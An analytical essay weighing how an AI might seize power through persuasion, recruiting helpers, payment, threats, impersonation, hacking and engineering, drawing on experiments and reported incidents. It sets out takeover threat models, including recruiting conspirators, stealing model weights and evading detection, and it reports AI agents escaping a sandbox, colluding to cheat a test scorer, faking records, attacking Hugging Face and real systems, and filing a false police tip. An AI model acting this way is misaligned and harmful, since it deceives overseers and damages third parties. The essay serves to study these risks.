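If an AI needs 20 helpers, one person in a hundred agrees, and one in a hundred of the rest goes to the police, it should expect about 20 reports. If one in ten agrees instead, it should expect about two. Extra persuasive skill therefore matters much more in a conspiracy than in a sales campaign, where refusals do almost no harm. An AI could also reduce the risk by starting with harmless requests or approaching only people who already seem sympathetic.

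### The argument from dictators

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI would need only a modest advantage over people in persuasion to take over. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries, so the essay concludes that an AI should be able to choose ambitious people and help them do the same. The writer was responding to a friend who thought that power resembles an efficient market, in which anyone who finds an easy way to gain it soon meets people who notice and push back. In the friend's view, a society adapts to such tricks, whereas a computer stays vulnerable until someone patches it.

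One objection is that even dictators have to work with other powerful people. The writer replies that twentieth-century dictators could still order people to build weapons and infrastructure, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI with that much influence could have people build whatever it needed to manage without them. Modern surveillance would also make it easier to check that subordinates were obeying.

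Another objection is that these men were lucky. Lenin, for example, failed for years before war created an opportunity for him. But open, calculated ambition for power is rare in the general population and common among dictators, which suggests that their efforts contributed to their success. Another reply is that an AI could also wait for an opportunity, and could help to destabilise a society that was too calm. It could also back many candidates at once and drop the ones who made no progress. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 candidates would give the AI a 63% chance of at least one success.

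That figure is too generous, because the candidates would compete with one another and exposing one would put everybody on guard against the rest. The essay also explains how an AI might put a friend in power better than it explains how the AI would control him afterwards. Dictators have their own aims and have often turned on the people who helped them. An AI that controlled one country would still not control the world, and Napoleon and Hitler both lost to coalitions of other countries.

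Still, if the comparison works at all, it supports a stronger claim than the essay's title. Lenin's powers of persuasion were human, so an AI in a similar position wouldn't need even slightly superhuman persuasion. But it would need the other things Lenin had, including a party, armed supporters and a collapsing state.

The writer also suggests that an AI could take a shortcut by winning over the head of an AI company. Such people expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have made, so they may be easier to convince than most. The AI could then hide spyware in the code that the company's models write for other businesses, and talk to the company's hundreds of millions of users. In this scenario, persuasion is mainly a way to make hacking possible.

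A commenter on the essay asked what an AI that was superb at persuasion but bad at engineering would do with its power. It would still depend on people if it couldn't design robots to replace them, and its rule might be much like that of a company boss who had imposed a set of values on everyone. Another commenter replied that the AI would convince people that AI was safe, get them to deploy robots that could run the economy faster than they otherwise would, and only then take over.

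This reply is plausible, but an AI that relied on persuasion would still need human engineers, or other AI systems, to supply the engineering skill it lacked. This approach would also take years, during which the AI would have to stay in favour and its developers would have to not replace it with a newer model.

A third commenter imagined a likeable but not especially clever AI bringing together a handful of talented people who trusted it and, through it, each other. Some would know about security and others about politics, since few people know about both. The AI would need little more than ordinary charm to do this. However, the commenter noted that the young technical people who would be most useful seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to AI.

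### The dog and the bone

Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help much less with persuasion than with engineering. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. The dog doesn't understand the argument and would keep the bone even if it did. Adults do understand arguments, but they also refuse to give up some things, however good the case for doing so.

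Kosoy replied that history and politics are full of manipulation with enormous effects. Kosoy also thought that taking the dog's bone probably wouldn't be hard for someone willing to be completely ruthless with intimidation. That is probably true, but intimidation, like offering the dog a steak, is a different method from persuasion. The example seems to show that cleverness alone has limits, but that these limits might not matter much to someone with other means.

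Barak and Kosoy also disagreed about how an AI could gain authority. Barak argued that people tend to distrust leaders who are unlike themselves, so an AI would have to be far better than human leaders before anyone put it in charge. Kosoy thought this might happen, but also that the AI could pose as a human or use one as a front, a job plenty of people would volunteer for if it brought them money and status.

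Alongside their forecast about elections, Narayanan and Kapoor made a more testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They pointed out that participants in earlier tests had little or nothing to lose. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

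*AI is Not Normal Technology* says events are already falsifying this prediction too. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually beat people in one-to-one debates. But winning a debate doesn't make anyone act against their interests. The essay also cites a few people who harmed themselves or tried to harm others after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are more relevant, but they don't compare AI with trained persuaders.

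### Trials against human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), he, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

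A conversation of about nine minutes with an AI model moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Combining the best model, instructions and training would move them by an estimated 15.9 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive models also tended to get more of their facts wrong.

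Larger models were more persuasive, but only slightly. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, so another ten points would take roughly a two-million-fold increase. Changes to the final stage of training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Using a scoring model to pick the most promising of a dozen or more possible replies added 2.3 points to open models, which suggests that developers could use measured attitude change as a training signal.

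*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people in earlier experiments, but many of those experiments gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid human persuaders for success and quiz takers for correct answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

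Quiz takers lost money when they accepted a wrong answer, so in a sense Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. But the quiz takers didn't know they were doing this, and some would have got the question wrong without any help. The human persuaders also had no special training. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions as quiz takers discovered that its advice was unreliable, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

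*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. Over four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat.

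| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual did better than the AI systems' average. Of the people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI systems still led by 4.1 points after this coaching.

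The AI lost that lead when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI without these limits wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead disappeared because the AI made fewer factual claims, whose number fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims seemed about equally persuasive.

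Word for word, these AI systems argued about as well as some of the world's best debaters, and their advantage came from saying more. An AI under the human-level ceiling, with arguments no better than a champion's, could therefore still persuade more people than any champion, even without running multiple copies, because it could say more in each conversation. The result may not extend to speech, because listeners can't absorb 300 words in a second. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters, as might people the listener already trusts.

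Both effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was small, but it came from a single conversation of about 14 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

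### From opinions to actions

A person can move from 40 to 53 on a scale of agreement without acting on the change. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions by entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

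However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few combinations, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the result for one strategy also suggests a weak link, since giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign.

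The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A takeover attempt would therefore get more help from people already sympathetic to the AI, or to a cause it could use, than from people it had converted. This fits the idea of searching a large population for a few willing helpers.

These actions all took little effort or money. When the researchers asked people to do a slightly tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and even that result depended on one of the petitions. In the trial against experts, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, three times the 7 pence that professional canvassers achieved. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a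 new donation.

Results may not carry over from one setting to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some of the experiments asked participants to commit money. The model could change what people believed and did, but its effects differed between health, finance and public policy, and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

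Helping an AI take over would require great sacrifice, secrecy and a long commitment, each of which makes persuasion harder. People asked to sacrifice a lot have a reason to look for flaws in the argument. They would also have to stay persuaded in the days afterwards, when they could talk to a spouse or a friend, whereas in the trials nobody argued the other side. A helper who has to keep working for a year could change their mind on any day. If each of 20 helpers independently has a 1% chance of confessing each week, the chance that they all stay silent for a year is about 0.003%.

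However, a mean shift of 13 points might come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, and the few would matter more to an AI looking for recruits. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots and sometimes wreck their own lives. Such cases show that AI can have an extreme influence on some people, but not that it can steer a chosen person toward a chosen goal. People in that state would also rarely be discreet or dependable accomplices.

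None of these trials both used trained human persuaders and exposed the people being persuaded to a serious loss, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains untested. It may stay untested, because it would be unethical to run an experiment on, for example, how many people an AI could persuade to sabotage a power station.

### What could replace persuasion

People often get others to do things without changing their minds. Employers pay them, blackmailers threaten them, business partners offer them something they want, and fraudsters impersonate someone they already obey. An AI could do all of these, and the table shows roughly how much of each a computer could check.

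| Substitute | What the AI needs | What a computer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money, and a way to send it | Whether a trade made a profit and whether the payment arrived | Payments leave records, and illegal work is hard to buy discreetly |
| Threats | Damaging secrets, or the ability to do harm | Whether stolen files are genuine; hardly ever whether the victim will give in | The victim becomes an enemy and may go to the police |
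| Honest bargains | Something valuable, such as software or a new drug | Whether the software works; a drug takes years of trials | The other side may stop cooperating once it has what it wants |
| Impersonation | A convincing voice or a stolen account | Whether the login works and how closely a voice matches | One phone call to the real person can expose it |

Paying people would probably reduce an AI's need for persuasion more than any other substitute. An AI that could earn money by trading or writing software could hire electricians, drivers and lawyers through ordinary advertisements, and most of them would never need to know who employed them. It could also divide a suspicious project into jobs that each looked innocent. Success at most of the skills this requires can be measured quickly and clearly, though somebody would still have to decide which jobs to order.

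An AI could also gain authority through honest bargains. A company might let an AI manage its network because the AI has found more faults than any employee, in which case its record is enough and it needs no clever talk. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that many people let it answer their messages. Such authority tends to be narrow, and the people who grant it can usually take it back. But an AI that already controlled important systems might need much less help from people to seize others.

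Impersonation exploits existing trust. An engineer may carry out an order from a manager's real account without needing to be convinced, so an AI that can break into the account may not need to persuade either of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging systems check users' identities and that these checks are likely to get stricter as AI becomes more powerful. An AI that relied on false identities would have to keep defeating them.

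These substitutes are weakest in the last stage of a takeover, when people have realised what is happening. Workers who took a job for the money may quit, and employees are unlikely to obey a manager's voice once they know it is fake. The AI would then need people who were loyal or frightened enough to keep working, or machines that could do their jobs.

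## Hacking

Hacking could give an AI computers, money and secrets, and a stolen account can replace some persuasion. An *exploit* is a program or message that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner never allowed. Running an exploit shows whether it works, so hacking is easier for a computer to grade than any other skill that would help in a takeover.

Developers often do this with capture the flag exercises. They hide a string of characters, the flag, on a machine where the AI isn't supposed to be able to read it, and the AI passes if it returns the string. The check takes a fraction of a second. If an attempt fails or wrecks the machine, the developers can restore a fresh copy and have the AI try again, and they can run thousands of attempts at once. This closely matches Wei's description of a task that suits training.

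*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives two reasons why AI has become dangerous sooner in hacking than in other fields. Hacking results are easy to check, and an entire cyberattack can take place online, while someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and a laboratory.

### Attack is easier to specify than defence

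In an exchange with Kosoy that also covered long-term planning, Barak said he thinks people with short-term AI tools could hold their own against an AI with long-term plans. Kosoy asked how people would tell those tools what to do in a cyberwar, given how hard it is to define "hacking" or "preventing hacking" precisely. Barak answered that hacking is well specified, because people already catalogue security flaws and score their severity, and anyone can test an exploit. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for this argument, but still thought the argument held for defence.

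In theory, a defender could write down exactly how a program should behave and then prove that it always behaves that way. Kosoy pointed out that for most real software, writing the description would take a colossal effort. The proof would also cover only what the description covers. If the description assumes that the computer's chips work perfectly, the proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit a flaw in a chip.

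Barak replied that the argument didn't depend on proofs of security, and expected attackers and defenders to keep racing to find flaws, as they do today, with AI helping both. Kosoy had meant only that people might struggle to give their AI the right instructions, and was not predicting which side would win.

Kosoy seems right that one working exploit proves a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks proves it is secure. Developers can therefore measure an AI's progress at breaking into systems more easily than its progress at securing them, although each exploit also shows defenders something to fix.

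### What models can do in tests

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks that claim against the public evidence, and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

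Mythos Preview was clearly a big improvement at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. The security firm XBOW, however,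 found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to the news site The Decoder.

Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill with exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. The model can thus build a verifier for a task that did not come with one.

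In accounts from two companies, AI models' advantage over the best human security researchers is mostly speed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model did not find any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control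 system, but a later version completed it in three of ten attempts.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

Nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The tests show that the model can keep a long attack on track, which takes some planning, but AISI had already chosen the target and the goal. It is also hard to tell why a model fails. The Decoder notes that the model may lack hacking skill or be unable to keep planning through a long, complicated attack.

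### Staying hidden and choosing targets

A real intruder might need to stay inside a network for months. A computer can grade some of this work, such as getting into a machine and then reaching the next one, by checking whether the intruder can read the files there. Grading how well the intruder is hiding is much harder, because defenders may not find the intruder until later, or may have already noticed and kept quiet so that they can watch.

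The same split appears in *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), a set of tests built from mistakes that hacking agents had made in real security work. Eight models tried each of 14 tasks five times. Software could check whether a model had solved a task, but three other AI models had to read the record of each run and vote on whether the model had been discreet. The judges tended to agree about careless handling of passwords but disagree about how much activity was too much.

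No model solved its tasks discreetly in more than 54% of runs. This figure understates how discreet the models were, because the total includes runs in which a model couldn't solve the task. Nobody had asked the models to be discreet, either. But in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers told an attacking agent to work slowly and blend in, and it still made so much noise that a defending AI easily detected it.

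Dawson and Wood suggest that training may reward models for breaking in without penalising them for leaving traces, though they did not test this. If they are right, part of the weakness may be easy to fix. Developers could install ordinary detection software on the practice machines and subtract points for every alarm, which would give them a verifier for one kind of stealth. An AI trained this way would learn to avoid these detectors, but it would learn less about avoiding unfamiliar ones, or about avoiding notice by an employee who wonders why a computer has become slow.

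Choosing what to attack is even harder to grade. Capturing a flag shows that an AI reached the machine it was told to reach, but in a takeover it would have to choose its own targets.

Human attackers can make these choices themselves and leave the rest to AI. Anthropic (2026) studied people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It concluded that the risk comes less from new exploits than from attackers being able to carry out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

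### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several of its models, with their usual refusals reduced, on a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. A model passes by using a known flaw in real software to obtain a secret string. The string doesn't show how the model got it, so in the standard version a second AI judges whether the model used the right flaw.

The models had no direct access to the internet, only to a service for installing software. OpenAI (2026) says the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, then broke into its systems and took the answers.

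METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' collaboration began when one of them decided it couldn't solve its task honestly and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used the board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

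The agents were inventive and surprisingly well organised. They divided up the work and shared what they found, and some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. But they badly misjudged their situation. Within four hours they had a method that gave them the answer to any task. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail obvious cheats. Their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to find out more about this scorer.

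The agents' stealth is harder to assess. Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the attack. According to The Decoder, it involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which is a conspicuous amount of activity. But OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Agents had been using similar message boards during training since May. CSIS reports that OpenAI discovered this only when it caused an outage, and that the agents had a new channel within days of OpenAI fixing the immediate flaws and resuming training.

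Some agents faked parts of their own records, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool a scorer. So they made little effort to hide from their developers, and went unnoticed for as long as they did because the developers were not watching closely enough. An AI that was trying to hide from people might go unnoticed for longer.

No one seems to have planned the attack in advance, so AI systems can do serious damage without a long-term plan. But the attack would have been a bad way to seek power, because the agents revealed what they could do and got the FBI involved, just to get a better score on a test. OpenAI then deactivated the model that had done most of the hacking.

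### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems. Anthropic examined four such incidents in September 2026. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 also needed a phone number to register an email address. It looked for money to buy a number and failed to get any, but found a free email service that worked just as well.

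Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the internet around it was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model more readily admitted that it might do real harm but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. Both would be dangerous in an AI with access to important systems, but they would also be serious weaknesses in an AI that had to judge when it was safe to act against people.

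Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions or was pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise. Even so, Anthropic took until August to find one of the four incidents, which happened in January. It tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the other three, and found that one system would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the targets weren't real.

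Mythos 5 behaved similarly when AISI tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were much milder. For example, Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a special key, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. One of Anthropic's smaller models told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Claude was persistent, but it needed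 little skill and no stealth, and a sensible person would have known not to give the police a false tip.

### What an AI could take, and what it could keep

An AI that wanted power, and was better at choosing its targets, could get several useful things by hacking.

| What it could take | How that would help | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | It could run more copies of itself | Disconnect the machines or cut off their electricity |
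| Money | It could hire people and rent computers | Freeze accounts and reverse some of the payments |
| Information | It could blackmail people, or learn whether anyone suspected it | Change passwords and plans, though the AI would still know the secrets |
| Its own parameters | It could survive if its developer deleted it | Look for the stolen copies and shut down the machines running them |
| Control of other people's systems, in order to disrupt them | It could slow down its opponents | Restore data from backups and repair equipment |

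An AI attempting a takeover could also break into rival AI companies and secretly change their models to serve its own ends. People might then rely on those models for defense.

But people can undo most of these gains once they know about them. In about 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It was one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks anyone had seen, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

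An exploit also tends to stop working once it has been used, because the flaw gets fixed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told the maker of the software service about the flaw its models had used, so that the maker could fix it. An AI with a secret store of such flaws would have to decide when to use each one, and whether to save them all for a single attack. These are strategic decisions that it couldn't practise in capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

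Hacking also wouldn't replace the technicians and power-station workers who keep the AI's computers running, or give the AI legitimacy. Soldiers and officials obey a government partly because they accept its right to give orders, and they would have no such reason to obey an AI that had stolen the government's passwords.

### Could hacking be enough on its own?

An older argument about AI risk suggests that hacking ability alone could be enough for a takeover. Discussions of the subject often assumed a superintelligence, which could take over the world almost by definition. This kept the discussion simple, but some people worried that it overlooked the danger of a fairly "dumb" AI with a *crucial capability*, a single skill good enough to win with. Such an AI might be so good at hacking, for instance, that one attack would grow into a takeover. The danger could also appear suddenly, since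 a small improvement in hacking skill might let an AI keep spreading instead of getting caught.

A simple model shows what snowballing requires. Suppose that each machine the AI controls lets it capture *b* more machines per day, while defenders recover a fraction *c* of the captured ones. Each day, the number of captured machines is multiplied by

1 + b − c.

If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, an AI that starts with 1,000 machines will have about 29,000 after ten days. But once people discover the attack, they will fix the flaws and start looking for captured machines. If *b* then falls to 0.1 and *c* rises to 0.5, the AI will have about 175 machines after another ten days.

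These numbers are made up, but they show that rapid growth isn't enough. Either the AI has to keep spreading faster than people can remove it, even after they know about it, or it has to use its head start to gain something they can't take back. In the first case, it would need something like Bostrom's hacking superpower, making it better than all the world's defenders together. In the second, it could be a weaker hacker, but it would need to stay hidden and have a good idea of what to take.

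No known AI system has come close to either. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and one company stopped them within days. This is only weak evidence about how easily an AI trying to take over could be stopped, because those agents were trying to get test answers and had little reason to keep control of the systems they entered. Later models will also be better at hacking.

An AI that could break into every computer in the world could threaten to shut down banks, hospitals and power grids, and many governments might give in. But if they refused and it carried out the threat, it could destroy the electricity supply and factories it depended on. People could also switch off the data centres, though this would do terrible harm, and the AI could not physically stop them.

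The crucial-capability argument would be much stronger in a world where robots maintained the power stations and automated weapons guarded them. An AI that hacked those machines could use them in place of the human workers and soldiers it lacked. The power an AI could gain through hacking alone therefore depends on how many such machines exist and whether it could build more.

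## Science, engineering and the physical means of control

No AI system can yet look after its own hardware. Data centres use electricity constantly, and their chips, pumps and power supplies wear out. Replacement chips come from a few factories, which rely on thousands of suppliers. An AI that meant to stay in power would have to keep all of this running. It would also have to stop people from retaking control, either with weapons it could operate itself or with people willing to guard its machines and enforce its orders.

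In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI trying to preserve itself would have reason to end its dependence on people, because those who supply its electricity can also cut it off. Until then, it might benefit from making and keeping a deal with people. Bengio and colleagues expect such a deal to last only until the AI could win without human help.

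### Destroying human power and replacing it

An AI would destroy human power if it left people unable to resist, for instance by wrecking their industry or killing most of them. It would replace human power if it could get people's current work done without their consent. Destruction is much easier. A storm can black out a city in an hour, and repair crews may need weeks to restore electricity.

Published arguments about AI risk often mention biological weapons. An attack with them could be among the worst disasters in history, but it would also kill or scatter the people who run power stations. Without staff and fuel deliveries, most electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and backup generators at data centres would not last much longer. An AI that attacked before it had replacements for these workers would destroy itself. If it had the replacements, people would have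 lost their main leverage over it, and it would have less need to attack them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as separate outcomes that each need their own explanation. For example, evidence that AI could black out a continent does not show that it could stop people from repairing the grid. A takeover also requires a working AI at the end, so a collapse of civilisation that destroyed the data centres would not count as one.

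Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that expects its developers to replace it with a newer version might attack even if it doubts its plan will work. It could then do enormous harm without taking over.

### From proofs to battlefields

To replace people, an AI would have to be very good at engineering. How fast it could improve depends on how quickly it can find out whether a design works, which varies enormously across science and technology.

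| Work | How someone checks it | Typical time for one check | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Minutes, even for a huge proof | Almost nothing |
| Design on a computer | Simulate it | Seconds to days | Whether the simulation matches reality |
| New molecule | Make it and measure it | Weeks | Whether it is useful outside the laboratory |
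| New factory | Build it and run it | Years | Whether it keeps running when a supplier fails |
| New weapon | Use it against an enemy | There may be no chance before a war | How the next enemy will adapt |

Mathematics is the easiest of these to check. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It is 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

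No person could read a proof that long, but computers could check it. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and an independent one took about 28 minutes on 80. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. People still had to make sure the computer had checked the right theorem. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis, which is only a couple of lines long, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

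Protein designs are harder to check because they have to be made and tested in a laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to something in the body. Two Claude models worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with almost no human help. They chose where on each target the binder should attach, generated candidates with specialist software, and screened them on the computer. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of the designs.

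The results were excellent by human standards. Claude produced binders for 14 of the 15 targets, and between 22.6% and 35.1% of its designs worked, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. But almost three-quarters of the designs failed in the laboratory, even though Claude had selected them after screening. The simulations helped Claude discard bad designs but couldn't replace laboratory tests.

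It was also hard to tell in advance where the simulations would be wrong. As many as 90% of the designs worked for some targets, but the laboratories could not confirm any of 90 designs for one large bacterial protein. On another difficult target, the weaker of the two models succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic does not know why. A binder is also only the first step towards a drug. Testing whether it is safe and helps patients usually takes years.

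A discovery from September 2026 shows how a quick search can lead to slow laboratory work. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and asked it to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude's agents worked without human input for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions and filed 19 reports for people to review.

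One AI agent found a long run of repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The layout resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software misses such oddities because it looks for features chosen in advance. Human experts can spot them, but there is far too much data for them to read.

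Laboratory tests confirmed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. But Constantin reports that the team had not shown that the enzyme was active, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes its function as unknown. The search took less than a day, but researchers must now work out what the system does by experiment. As with the virus, they have no known answer to check their results against.

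Claude’s share of the credit is also disputed. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers a complaint from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If they did, the discovery is weaker evidence that AI can choose promising research directions by itself.

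Factories and weapons are even harder to check. An advanced chip factory takes years and more than ten billion dollars to build, and some of its faults appear only when it runs at full scale. Weapons can fail because they weren't tested under realistic conditions. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo it had hardly ever tested with a live warhead, partly because each torpedo was so expensive. The torpedo ran too deep and often exploded too early or not at all. The navy took almost two years of war to find and fix the faults.

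### When thinking faster stops helping

A brilliant theorist can work out a lot from known facts, but nobody can deduce exactly how a new alloy will crack after a year of vibration without the relevant measurements. An AI would have to run the test too.

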